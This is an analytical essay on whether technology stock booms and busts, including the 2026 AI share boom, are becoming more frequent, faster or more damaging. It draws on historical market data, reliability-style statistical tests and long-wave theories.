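Explosive growth in a share price can be rational. The share in the earlier example will pay its owner $6 next year, and its profits are expected to grow by 3% a year. Suppose investors lower the return they require from 9% to 6%, in steps of half a percentage point.

| Required return | Justified price | Rise from previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0% | $100 | – |
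| 8.5% | $109 | 9.1% |
| 8.0% | $120 | 10.0% |
| 7.5% | $133 | 11.1% |
| 7.0% | $150 | 12.5% |
| 6.5% | $171 | 14.3% |
| 6.0% | $200 | 16.7% |

The price accelerates even though the required return falls at a constant pace and the share is correctly valued throughout. Phillips and colleagues recognised this from the start and described their test as compatible with both rational and irrational explanations. The test can also miss overpricing. A share that jumps from $100 to $200 in a day on a false rumour and then stays there is badly overpriced, but its price does not keep accelerating.

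None of the three studies covers the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026. Basele and colleagues' data end in January 2025, Chen and colleagues' data end in December 2025, and Sarkar and Wells finished their paper in May 2026. The studies therefore cannot show whether the episodes at TSMC, Alphabet and Micron ended in a crash.

The tests also need hundreds of frequent market prices, which private companies do not have. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares during any of these studies, and their valuations changed mainly when they raised money. Wang and Chen, who ran no tests of their own, think the risk of a bubble is highest among private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. If they are right, the tests have mostly covered companies where the risk is lower.

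### Are explosive episodes getting shorter?

The detected episodes seem at first to have become much shorter. The lengths in this table include both the first and the last month.

| Series and study | Episode | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq (Phillips and colleagues, 2007) | June 1995 to August 2001 | 6 years 3 months |
| Nasdaq (Sarkar and Wells) | April 1995 to September 2000 | 5 years 6 months |
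| Nasdaq (Chen and colleagues, unadjusted) | November 1999 to March 2000 | 5 months |
| Nasdaq (Chen and colleagues, adjusted) | December 1999 to March 2000 | 4 months |
| Nasdaq (Basele and colleagues) | December 2022 to January 2025 | At least 2 years 2 months |
| Nvidia (Sarkar and Wells) | Within November 2023 to September 2024 | 8 or 11 months |

Nvidia's episode was much shorter than the five and a half years that Sarkar and Wells found for the Nasdaq, but this is weak evidence that booms are speeding up, because it compares a single share with an index. A fair comparison would need the same test on leading shares of the 1990s, such as Cisco. Estimates for the dot-com boom alone range from four months to more than six years, so the measured length can depend more on the method than on which boom is studied. The only AI episode in the index was still under way when the data ended, so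 the data don't show its full length.

Two studies, one by Sarkar and Wells and the other by Chen and colleagues, each used a single method to test the Nasdaq during the dot-com and AI booms. Both found explosive growth in the dot-com boom but none in the AI boom. This is evidence against the claim that booms build up faster each time, at least for the index as a whole, but it is modest because Sarkar and Wells used 30 years of data for the dot-com test and about six for the AI test, and a shorter record makes an episode harder to detect.

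## Are technology booms and crashes coming closer together?

Studies that use one rule to identify booms across the whole record give no sign that share-price booms are becoming more frequent. In lists of well-known technology booms, the gaps get shorter towards the present, but adding three little-known nineteenth-century booms removes most of that trend.

### Booms and crashes in the whole market

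Goetzmann and colleagues counted booms in a monthly index of 100 large American companies from 1792 to 2024, using several thresholds for a boom. The table gives the number of months in which the index passed each threshold, and how many of those months were followed within five years by another gain of the same size or a fall that wiped out the whole gain.

| Size of boom | Months that qualified | Another gain as large | Full reversal |
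|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in three years | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% in three years | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% in three years | 65 | 7 | 10 |
| 25% in one year | 315 | 161 | 37 |
| 50% in one year | 43 | 18 | 8 |

The index never doubled within twelve months. In 47 months it was at least 30% lower than a year earlier, and in nine of those it was at least 50% lower.

These counts are much larger than the number of separate events. If the index is double its level of three years earlier in every month from January to June, one boom is counted six times. Goetzmann and colleagues warn that the ten reversals after a doubling may come from only one or two episodes.

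They counted industry booms in two samples that cover different eras, though they did not divide the results for the whole market by period. An industry had a boom if it at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 52 booms among 68 industries between 1871 and 1938, and 48 among 49 industries between 1926 and 2024.

The later sample covers about 30 more years but fewer industries, so the fairest comparison is the number of booms per industry per year. The early sample has 68 industries over 68 years, which gives at most 4,624 years of industry data and about 1.1 booms per 100 years. The later one has 49 industries over 99 years, which gives about 4,851 years of data and 1.0 booms per 100. Some of the early industries, such as carmaking, did not exist for the whole period, so the true early rate was higher. However, the early sample also divides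 the economy into smaller industries, whose share prices are more volatile, and this may raise its count of booms. The two rates are close enough that a large increase is unlikely despite either problem.

Data from other countries are more useful for judging how often booms end in crashes. In his earlier study of world stock markets, Goetzmann examined 3,514 annual returns and found 58 cases in which a country's market doubled in a calendar year after inflation. Four of those markets halved the next year and another four doubled again. Within five years, ten had halved and 13 had doubled again. The markets that halved include Germany's after 1940, Norway's after 1973 and Argentina's after 1979, but none of those booms is known as a technology boom. Calendar-year data also miss any boom that starts in one year and ends in the next, so the list can't be used to measure the time between booms.

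### Industry booms since 1928

Greenwood and colleagues dated every industry boom they found in the United States between January 1928 and March 2012. They defined a boom in nearly the same way as Goetzmann and colleagues, and counted a crash if the industry then fell at least 40% from a high point within two years. Of the 40 booms they found, 21 were followed by a crash.

| Period | Booms | Booms that crashed |
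|---|---|---|
| 1928–1929 | 4 | 4 |
| 1930s | 3 | 2 |
| 1940s | 1 | 0 |
| 1950s | 2 | 0 |
| 1960s | 9 | 3 |
| 1970s | 6 | 3 |
| 1980s | 3 | 2 |
| 1990s | 6 | 3 |
| 2000 to March 2012 | 6 | 4 |

The 1960s had the most booms. Many of these booms happened together, and counting those as single episodes reduces the 21 that crashed to eight episodes, around 1929, 1937, 1961, 1968, 1972, 1980, 2000 and 2008. The gaps between them are 8, 24, 7, 4, 8, 20 and 8 years, which shows no shortening.

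Most of the eight booms had little to do with new technology. The industries that crashed after 1972 were entertainment, restaurants and hotels, and those of 2007 and 2008 were steel and coal. Only 1929 and 2000 were mainly technology booms, and they were 71 years apart. The rule also excludes some episodes that historians remember, in electronic equipment around 1961 and in computer hardware around 1968 and 1983, although shares in many individual companies soared.

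Crashes of any kind may even have become less common. Over the full record, an American industry had a 14% chance of a 40% fall in a randomly chosen two-year period, but after 1970 the chance was only 11%. Since 1970 is about the midpoint of the data, the chance before then must have been around 17%.

The definition of a boom strongly affects how often booms appear to crash. Greenwood and colleagues found that a fifth of booms crashed when they required a gain of 50%, compared with twelve out of fifteen when they required 150%. A list that uses a strict definition for the distant past and a loose one for recent decades will therefore mix different kinds of event.

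### Starting from inventions instead of crashes

Another way to avoid relying on famous crashes is to list important inventions first and then look for booms. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and checked their ideas against 30 later ones. Some innovations, including polyester and the laser, produced no boom and bust.

Some new technologies never set off a boom, so the time between booms depends on more than the pace of invention. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that a bubble needs companies whose fortunes depend closely on the new technology and whose shares the public can buy. A bubble is also more likely when nobody knows how the technology will make money, a persuasive story attracts investors, and many of those investors are beginners. Opening stock markets to more people could therefore set off booms without any new invention,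 as in Zeira's theory.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) tested for bubbles in the share prices of companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000. It found bubbles for about 73% of the innovations, according to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*. That is about 37 bubbles in 175 years, or one every five years on average. Lists of famous technology booms contain only a handful for the same period.

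The difference arises partly because a single company's shares can boom while its industry does not. But Sorescu and colleagues also found that better-known innovations had larger bubbles. The booms that people remember are not a random sample, so the gaps between them may be weak evidence about the gaps between all booms.

### Perez's five surges

The economist Carlota Perez has the best-known theory of why technology booms recur. She argues that clusters of related technologies spread through the economy in surges lasting about half a century. In the first two or three decades, which she calls the installation period, investors fund experiments and new infrastructure. The period ends in a speculative frenzy and a crash. After a difficult adjustment, the technologies spread more steadily and bring wider prosperity, as Wladawsky-Berger (2024) explains on his blog.

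The table gives the usual starting dates for her five surges and the crash in the middle of each. Several of the crashes were part of crises that lasted for years, so the single dates are approximate.

| Surge | Start | Crash | Years since previous crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton machinery and canals | 1771 | 1793 | – |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1847 | 54 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1893 | 46 |
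| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929 | 36 |
| Computers and telecommunications | 1971 | 2000 | 71 |

The average gap between crashes is 52 years. The gaps shrank from 54 years to 46 and then 36 by 1929, but the next gap was the longest of all. The apparent acceleration up to 1929 could have been chance, since three random gaps come out in descending order one time in six.

Critics object that such dates are chosen to fit the theory. Perez does not count the American railroad bust of 1873 among her five central crashes, although it bankrupted hundreds of companies. She can place it late in the railway surge, when investors look for new places to put their money. That may be historically accurate, but a theory that allows extra booms at almost any stage does not predict when the next one will come.

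Perez has also changed her view of when the most recent crash ended. In an interview for CIO Insight's *Talkin' 'bout Information Revolutions*, she said the Nasdaq's collapse had divided the computer surge into two halves, as the crash of 1929 had divided the previous one. No golden age had arrived by 2019, when, according to Stratechery, she compared the present to the 1930s, counted "2 frenzies" in the same surge, and extended the turning point to include the recession after 2008. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025 she was still describing a turning point.

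A turning point that lasts 25 years takes up half of a normal surge, and dates this flexible cannot show whether surges are speeding up. It is still reasonable to revise a theory when prosperity does not come when expected, and Perez's claim is more about the order of the phases than their exact length.

An AI crash could be evidence of either the slowest cycle on record or the fastest, depending on which surge AI belongs to. If the crash completes the turning point of the computer surge, the gap since 1929 will be about 97 years. If AI is the start of a new surge with its own crash, the gap since 2000 will be only about 26 years. Perez favours the view that AI belongs to the existing surge, arguing in a Project Syndicate article that no single technology can drive a surge by itself, however powerful it is.

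### Are long waves getting shorter?

Perez's theory grew out of older work on "long waves", decades-long rises and falls in economic growth. In the 1920s, the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev identified three of these waves, and in 1939 Joseph Schumpeter linked each to particular technologies, as Perez recounts in *Second machine age or fifth technological revolution*.

Some writers think these waves are speeding up. In 1999 *The Economist* published a widely copied chart in which successive waves of innovation lasted 60, 55, 50, 40 and 30 years. Five random durations would run from longest to shortest only about once in 120 tries, so the pattern looks impressive.

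However, the 30-year wave ran from 1990 to 2020, so most of it was a forecast. The other durations are round numbers that depend on where the chart's author drew the boundaries. Another chronology, based on work from 1993, gives the first four waves lengths of about 55, 56, 41 and at least 63 years. The starting dates in the table of Perez's surges are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. In both series, the periods get shorter and then longer again.

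Economists disagree about what marks the start of a technology wave, so looking more closely at the dates cannot settle whether waves are coming closer together. The start could be an invention, its first profitable use or a rise in economic growth, and these may be decades apart. For example, the first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

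### Which booms since 2002 should count?

Several smaller episodes followed the dot-com crash, and anyone listing technology booms has to decide whether to include them. The table gives one measure of each.

| Boom | Measure | Peak | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | WilderHill New Energy Global Innovation Index | December 2007 | About 75% by March 2009 |
| Cryptocurrency | Bitcoin | December 2017 | About 84% by December 2018 |
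| Pandemic-era technology shares | ARK Innovation fund | February 2021 | About 80% by December 2022 |
| Cryptocurrency | Bitcoin | November 2021 | About 77% by November 2022 |

High oil prices and government subsidies helped set off the clean-energy boom. Investors bought shares in makers of solar panels, wind turbines and biofuels. Venture capital funds put more than $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. The S&P 500 also fell by 57% during the financial crisis, so clean energy's own bust accounts for only part of the 75% fall.

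Bitcoin rose from about $1,000 at the start of 2017 to nearly $20,000 that December. Start-ups raised billions of dollars by selling their own digital tokens, many of which became worthless. Bitcoin then reached about $69,000 in 2021. Neither episode was a technology boom under a strict definition, because a bitcoin is not a share in a company and pays its owner no profits. Anyone who includes Bitcoin in the count also has to decide whether its two booms, only four years apart, were separate events.

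During the pandemic, people worked and shopped from home while interest rates were close to zero. The ARK Innovation fund, which held fast-growing companies such as Tesla and Zoom, more than quadrupled between March 2020 and February 2021. This boom and the second cryptocurrency boom ended within a year of each other, and higher interest rates contributed to both busts, so it is reasonable to count them as one episode, dated 2021.

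A spending threshold would exclude most of these cases. British railways, American railroads, telecom and AI each absorbed more than 1% of GDP a year at their height, and American power companies came close to that in the 1920s. Neither clean energy in 2007 nor cryptocurrency did. A list of five large booms, dated 1845, 1873, 1929, 2000 and perhaps 2026, is therefore defensible. These are the years in which share prices peaked, except for 1873, which is the year of the panic; American share prices had peaked a year earlier.

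### A test for bunching

Engineers face a similar problem when they check whether a machine is breaking down more often as it ages. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an American government handbook for engineers, covers several tests for this, including the Laplace test, which compares the average date of the breakdowns with the midpoint of the period. The two dates should be close if breakdowns happen at random but at a steady rate, and the average will be later if they bunch towards the end.

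The test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

score = (average date − midpoint) ÷ (length of period ÷ √(12 × number of events))

If booms come at a steady rate, the score will be above 1.64 only about 5% of the time. A negative score means the booms bunch towards the beginning.

The count here runs from 1840 to 2026, a period of 186 years with its midpoint in 1933. On the short list, the peaks before 2026 came 5, 33, 89 and 160 years after the start, or 71.75 years on average. The score is therefore:

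(71.75 − 93) ÷ (186 ÷ √48) = −21.25 ÷ 26.8 ≈ −0.8

This gives no sign of acceleration. The longer list adds bicycles in 1896, electronics in 1961, computers in 1968, personal computers in 1983, clean energy in 2007, cryptocurrency in 2017 and the double boom of 2021. The eleven peaks before 2026 came an average of 114.5 years after the start:

(114.5 − 93) ÷ (186 ÷ √132) = 21.5 ÷ 16.2 ≈ 1.3

Chance alone would produce a score this high about 9% of the time, so the longer list hints at acceleration without establishing it.

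Both calculations treat 2026 as the end of the record, not as a peak. Engineers likewise don't count the last breakdown when they stop observing a machine at the moment it fails, because that breakdown falls at the end of the period by design. The AI boom is similar, since it is the reason people are asking about spacing now. Counting 2026 as a peak, or starting the record at the first peak instead of five years before it, raises the scores.

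| Method | Short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 to 2026, with 2026 as the end of the record | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1840 to 2026, with 2026 as a peak | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 1845 to 2026, using only the peaks in between | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The short list's low scores are weak evidence against acceleration, because four peaks are too few for the test to work well. One of the peaks was in 1845, so the first score could reach 1.64 only if the other three had an average date of about 2021, which is not plausible.

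Another test in the handbook compares every pair of gaps between events and counts how often the later gap is longer. On the short list, the gaps are 28, 56, 71 and 26 years. The later gap is longer in three of the six pairs, which is the average expected by chance. The latest gap is shorter than the two before it but almost the same as the first.

On the longer list, the gaps are 28, 23, 33, 32, 7, 15, 17, 7, 10, 4 and 5 years. Of the 55 possible pairs of gaps, the later one is longer in only 10, while chance would produce 27 or 28 on average. According to NIST, a count of 12 or less is significant at the 99% level. The gaps on this list have clearly shrunk, and chance is a poor explanation. But the test is reliable only if the list is complete, or at least equally incomplete for every period.

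### What three forgotten booms do to the trend

People remember small booms from their own lifetimes better than those from the nineteenth century. If booms had always occurred every ten years, a list that included every boom since 1960 but only one in three before then would make the gaps appear to shrink from 30 years to ten.

The longer list fits this description. It has four peaks in the 120 years before 1960, or one every 30 years, and eight in the 66 years since, or about one every eight years. If booms had always come at the recent rate, there would have been 14 or 15 before 1960, and the list would be missing about ten of them.

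At least three technology booms occurred between the early 1850s and the early 1880s. American railroad shares peaked in 1853 and then fell by 58%, and Britain had another railway boom in the mid-1860s. A boom in electric lighting followed in London in 1882. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of that year. In mid-May, shares in the leading company, Anglo-American Brush, lost £600,000 of their value in three days.

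All three have a good claim to a place on a list that includes personal computers in 1983, when the Nasdaq fell by only 32%. If they are added, and 2026 is again treated as the end of the record, the average peak comes 95.7 years after 1840, less than three years past the midpoint of the record. The Laplace score drops from 1.3 to 0.2, and the comparison of gaps is no longer significant. The later gap is longer in 36 of 91 pairs, and chance alone would produce an average of 45 or 46.

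Bitcoin also boomed and crashed in 2011 and 2013, losing more than 80% of its value each time. Adding those two peaks to the original longer list pushes the result the other way, raising the score from 1.3 to 2.0, which is statistically significant. A researcher could therefore reach either conclusion by adding two or three real events.

Poor memory may not explain all of the missing booms, because some never happened. Charles Brush demonstrated his electric street lights in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879, and people there marveled at them as much as Londoners later did. But the lights set off a share boom in London and not in Cleveland, where a small group of wealthy businessmen supplied most of the money and rarely sold their shares. London's stock exchange listed smaller companies than New York's and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay, which made speculation much easier.

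The long quiet period in the middle of the twentieth century also seems to have been real. The Depression drove many Americans out of the stock market, and Goldfarb and Kirsch note that Wall Street's next big speculative episode came almost two generations later. In industry data, Greenwood and colleagues found only three booms in the 1940s and 1950s, and none of them crashed.

The list has no steady trend once the three forgotten booms are included. From 1845 to 1896 the peaks were about ten years apart on average. The next two gaps were 33 and 32 years, and from 1961 to 2026 the average gap was about nine years. Booms have become much more frequent since the middle of the twentieth century, but they are hardly more frequent than in Victorian times.

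Even this comparison is rough, because the early peaks come from both Britain and the United States, while most of the later ones are American. The university lecture slides *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* (Lindqvist, 2014) describe a pooled test that allows each machine to have its own breakdown rate. A similar test could treat each country separately, but it would need a complete list of peaks for both, and the list used here includes no purely British boom after 1896.

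## Does each boom rise and fall faster than the last?

AI shares took almost three years to double on the way to their October 2026 peak, longer than shares took in any of five earlier booms. But the AI boom looks quick under a different rule for dating its start. Busts became shorter between the 1840s and the 1890s, and the largest ones have stayed about the same length since.

### How long prices took to rise and fall

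The website *Railway Mania* describes British railway shares doubling between 1843 and the autumn of 1845. In most accounts, the dot-com boom began in 1995 and lasted five years. By those dates, the dot-com boom was slower, but nothing notable happened to the Nasdaq at the start of 1995, and a fair comparison needs to date every boom by the same rule.

In the table, the peak is the index's highest close, and the fall runs from there to the lowest close before the index regained that peak or the data ended. One of two rules sets the start of a boom. The doubling rule uses the last day before the peak when the index closed at or below half its peak level. The 20% rule uses the low point of the last fall of at least 20% before the peak. All lengths are in months.

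| Boom and index | Peak | Rise (doubling rule) | Rise (20% rule) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, all shares | Aug 1845 | About 31 | At least 31 | 56 |
| British bicycles, weighted by size | May 1896 | Under 5 | – | 31 |
| 1920s, Dow Jones industrials | Sep 1929 | 22 | 96 | 34 |
| Personal computers, Nasdaq Composite | Jun 1983 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Dot-com, Nasdaq Composite | Mar 2000 | 7 | 17 | 31 |
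| AI, Nasdaq 100 | Oct 2026 | 35 | 18 | 1.5 so far |

The railway figures are rough because the index begins in January 1843, when it already stood at about half its peak.

In 2000, one could fairly argue that booms were speeding up. Excluding bicycles, the time shares took to double had fallen from about 31 months to 22, then 10, then 7 in successive booms. But AI shares later took 35 months to double.

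No trend in boom length holds under all three rules. Under the 20% rule, the dot-com and AI booms are almost the same length, because AI shares fell 23% in early 2025 and the count restarts from there. Under a 30% rule, the Nasdaq's 29.6% fall in 1998 no longer restarts the count, so the dot-com boom starts in October 1990 and lasts more than nine years. The personal-computer boom starts in 1974 and lasts almost nine years, while the 1920s boom still lasts eight. The AI boom, counted from December 2022, lasts less than four years and is the shortest of the four.

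The falls are easier to date. The older railway index that Odlyzko uses also fell until the end of 1849, so the railways' long decline appears in more than one index. The later bicycle, 1929 and dot-com busts took 31, 34 and 31 months. Some smaller booms had shorter busts. The ARK Innovation fund's bust, for example, took 22 months.

In all five finished cases, the fall lasted longer than the doubling before it, though the first weeks of a crash are sudden.

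### Do people adopt new technologies faster?

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It found average lags of 75 years for rail freight, 51 for the telephone, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

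The decline is real but uneven. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, partly because the paper dates them from a laboratory cell in 1954 and a General Motors prototype in 1973. The paper's headline lag of 15 years for the period after 2000 is also puzzling, because the only technologies it lists from those years are 3G and 4G mobile networks, at 7 and 2 years. The average for everything invented since 1950 is about 17 years.

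These averages mostly describe how technologies spread to poorer countries, while the booms in the table began in rich ones. In advanced economies, Fink and colleagues find that the lag is about 0.7% shorter for each year later a technology appeared, so it halves about every century. They date railways from 1825 and the internet from 1983. Railway shares took 31 months to double. If booms shortened at the same rate as the lag, internet-era shares should have taken about 11 months. They took seven, which fits reasonably well.

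AI does not fit this pattern, because people adopted it quickly but AI shares took five times as long to double as shares did in the dot-com boom. Ahamed writes that people took up large language models faster than virtually any other major innovation of the past century, and survey evidence supports him. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. They estimate that the internet reached about 20% in two years and the personal computer about 20% in three.

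One likely reason is that investors can't tell from the number of users how much a technology will earn. ChatGPT had a free version from its first day, so millions of people could adopt it without showing that anyone would pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. Quick adoption should shorten a boom only if it also brings quick evidence about profits, and investors were still arguing about profits four years after ChatGPT's release.

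### Faster news and trading

Faster news seems to have sped up the start of busts, but most of that change had happened by 1929. Railway shares stayed near their peak for two months in 1845 and had lost 18% after almost four months. The Dow lost 19.8% in the 50 days to 23 October 1929. In 2026 the Nasdaq 100 also lost 19.8%, in 45 days. The Nasdaq Composite fell faster in 2000, losing 25% in 33 days.

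Investors in 1929 already had the stock ticker, a telegraph that normally printed prices within minutes of a trade. Cutting that delay to milliseconds matters a lot to a trading firm, but it makes no real difference to the length of a boom that lasts for years. Even if news took ten days to reach an investor in 1845, instant news would have shortened a boom of about 940 days by only ten days.

Communication delays could add up if enthusiasm passed from one group of investors to another. Twenty steps of ten days each would take 200 days, and instant communication would remove nearly all of that time. Faster communication may have helped to shorten booms between the 1840s and the 1920s, but it cannot explain why AI shares took longer to double than the Dow had in the 1920s.

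Prices can also swing sharply on news and end up almost where they started. The S&P 500 closed at 7,298.34 on 27 November 2026, according to Reuters. After a rally on 1 December and the sell-off over OpenAI's revenue on 4 December, it closed at 7,297.07, according to Xinhua, about one point lower than a week earlier.

### Small investors and ready capital

Cheap access to shares can make their prices rise faster, at least in a small market. Bicycle companies priced most of their shares at £1, and the bicycle index more than doubled within five months. Large American brokers stopped charging commission on share trades in 2019, and the ARK fund more than quadrupled in the 11 months after March 2020. But AI shares took nearly three years to double, although investors could trade them just as cheaply.

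The railway boom also didn't need crowds of small investors. Campbell and Turner found that working-class subscribers supplied about 0.1% of the capital for new lines, while the top 1% of subscribers supplied 31.3%. The list for the peak year leaves out small subscriptions, so the true share of ordinary investors was somewhat higher, though probably still modest. The 10% deposit made the shares easy to buy.

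Buying on credit also affects how fast a bust unfolds, depending on the terms of the loan. Brokers in 1929 could demand more cash within a day, which forced quick sales. Railway companies called for their money over several years, so investors sold slowly and the decline dragged on.

Large pools of capital mainly affect how fast companies can build. Ahamed calculates that the $100 million Jay Cooke failed to raise for the Northern Pacific railroad would be over $1 trillion today, relative to the world economy. The five hyperscalers expect to spend about $800 billion in 2026 alone, mostly with money from their own businesses.

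A company with that much money can also keep building after its shares collapse. Meta's shares fell by more than three-quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, yet its capital spending rose from about $19 billion in 2021 to $31 billion in 2022. Ready capital can therefore make spending rise faster in a boom and fall more slowly afterwards.

This protection is weaker now that some hyperscalers spend more cash than they bring in. Ahamed notes that more and more data centres depend on bonds, private credit funds and securitised debt. Lenders can refuse to renew a loan much faster than a profitable company runs out of profits. Borrowing has also become expensive. Even the American government was paying 5.02% on ten-year debt on 4 December.

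### Are growth and its swings accelerating towards a fixed date?

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, make a much bolder claim. They argue that population, economic output and share prices have all been growing at an accelerating rate, with ever quicker swings, towards a break around 2052. Their starting point is an equation for the speed of growth:

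increase per year = *r* × size^(1 + *δ*)

If *δ* is zero, this is ordinary compound growth, and every doubling takes the same time. If *δ* is above zero, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. For example, with *δ* equal to 1, an index that grows by 1% a year at a level of 100 grows by 2% a year at 200 and 4% at 400. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so any number of doublings fits within 100 years.

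The solution to the equation is:

size = constant × (*T* − *t*)^(−1/*δ*)

Here *t* is the current date and *T* is the critical time, when the formula gives an infinite size. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Johansen and Sornette read the singularity as a sign that the present kind of growth must give way to something else, not as a forecast of infinitely many people or infinitely high share prices.

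Economics offers a reason to expect such growth. More people produce more ideas, and better technology feeds a larger population, which produces ideas faster still. Knowledge and capital can also produce explosive growth together, even if neither would alone. Suppose the growth of knowledge depends on existing knowledge to the power 0.7 and on capital to the power 0.5. Doubling knowledge alone raises its growth by only 62%, which is too little for an explosion. But capital grows along with knowledge, and the two powers add up to more than 1, so growth is explosive.

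The swings come from the log-periodic formula that Sornette also used to forecast individual crashes. In the Dow fit, each swing is about 2.6 times shorter than the one before, ignoring a correction that lets this ratio change gradually. If one swing peaked 100 years before the critical time, the next three would peak about 38, 14 and 5 years before it. Johansen and Sornette regard bubbles lasting one to eight years as smaller versions of the same process.

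#### What has happened since 2001

They fitted the formula to the Dow from 1790 to 1999 and forecast its level for the following decades. The index was created in 1896, so for earlier years they used an extension by the Foundation for the Study of Cycles.

| Dow level | Forecast date | First close above it |
|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 2018–2020 | November 2021 |
| 40,000 | 2018–2020 | May 2024 |
| 100,000 | 2026 | Not reached |

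The Dow closed at 50,760.79 on 4 December 2026, about half the forecast. Johansen and Sornette had warned readers to take forecasts near the singularity with a "hand-full of salt".

Even a correct forecast would have been weak evidence of acceleration, because the Dow would have reached roughly 100,000 by the end of 2026 if it had kept growing at its 1950–2000 rate of about 8.4% a year. It has actually grown by about 5.7% a year since the start of 2000. Starting near the top of the dot-com boom makes later growth look a little slower, but growth has plainly not sped up.

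Population growth has slowed too. The world's population doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion in the 47 years to 1974, then took 48 years to double again, reaching 8 billion in 2022. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population alone, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. On that day there were about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year.

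Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970. They attributed the slowdown to friction, which smooths out any real singularity, and took it as a sign that the transition had begun. This makes the theory hard to test, since both acceleration and deceleration can be taken as evidence for it.

#### Problems with fitting the curve

Several quite different curves fit the data almost equally well. The best fits without the swings gave critical times of 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P 500. Fitting the population data with the swings included gave two solutions, 2056 and 2079. The published range of 2052 plus or minus 10 years comes from refitting the population formula after adding or removing a few data points, and it excludes the second solution.

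For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette kept five fits and discarded most of the others because their values fell outside chosen limits. They took some of those limits from earlier studies of crashes, so the two-century curve resembles ordinary bubbles partly because of how they selected the fits.

Inflation also makes the Dow's growth accelerate. American consumer prices were no higher in 1900 than in 1800, but they rose more than ninefold between 1945 and 2000. An index in dollars would therefore grow faster over time even if the real value of companies grew at a constant rate. Johansen and Sornette tried removing an average inflation rate of 4% and saw a similar pattern, but subtracting a constant rate cannot correct for a rising inflation rate.

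A curve without a singularity can also describe the long history of output. The economist Robin Hanson modeled that history as three periods of ordinary exponential growth, for hunting, farming and industry, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. His model allows for another jump in the growth rate but does not set a date for it.

Johansen and Sornette also cite a study by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou of 14 economic crises, from the Neolithic to 1975. The time remaining to a critical date around 2080 shrinks by a factor of about 1.32 from each crisis to the next. Continuing the series gives crises in about 2000, 2020 and 2034. The first two dates look accurate, but the critical date is uncertain by 30 years, and moving it to 2050 gives about 1993, 2007 and 2017 instead. A forecast this imprecise will usually be close to some crisis. The list also has one entry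 for the 3,500 years after 6500 BC and four for the 160 years before 1975, which may reflect better records as much as more frequent crises.

### Why spending may not speed up

Data centres need electricity, and connecting new supplies to the American grid has become slower. The typical power project that opened in 2023 had applied for its connection nearly five years earlier, up from less than two years for projects that opened in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Builders can avoid part of the wait. xAI took 122 days to open the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 2024, using an old factory and gas turbines on the site.

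Politics could cause further delay. Voters backed limits on data centres in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Such limits would slow construction, which might lengthen the boom by spreading the same spending over more years, or shorten it by persuading investors to give up sooner.

Long contracts keep customers paying after opinion has changed. OpenAI, for example, agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. But the payments continue only as long as the customer can afford them. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years on 4 December 2026, when investors reacted to OpenAI's disappointing revenue.

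Spending can fall faster than it rose. According to Slok, American housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, or by more than 1 percentage point a year. In the preceding boom, it had risen by about half a point a year at its fastest. Telecom capex fell by nearly 0.4 points a year after 2000, having risen by about 0.15 points a year at its fastest.

Slok warns that AI spending could fall about as fast as it rises, which he puts at 0.85 points a year. If it followed housing and telecom, it would fall by nearly 2 points a year, more than twice as fast. British railway spending fell more gradually after 1847 because half-finished lines earned nothing. A half-built data centre earns nothing either, but a company can put up the building and still decide not to fill it with chips, which are the larger part of the cost.

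## Do the busts do more economic damage than they used to?

Technology busts have not become steadily more damaging. The worst slump came after 1929, while the American recession of 2001, which followed the dot-com bust, was one of the mildest on record. Debt, banks and government policy explain more of the difference than the size of the boom does. An AI bust could still do more damage than the dot-com bust did, partly because governments are now less able to soften it.

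### What followed each bust

Britain had a financial crisis in 1847, but the railways were only one cause. The potato crop had failed and grain harvests were poor, so Britain imported food and paid for much of it in gold. The Bank of England raised interest rates to protect its reserves. Wheat prices then halved between May and September, which ruined merchants who had bought at the peak, and several banks failed that autumn. The panic ended soon after 25 October, when the government let the Bank issue more notes than its gold would normally have allowed.

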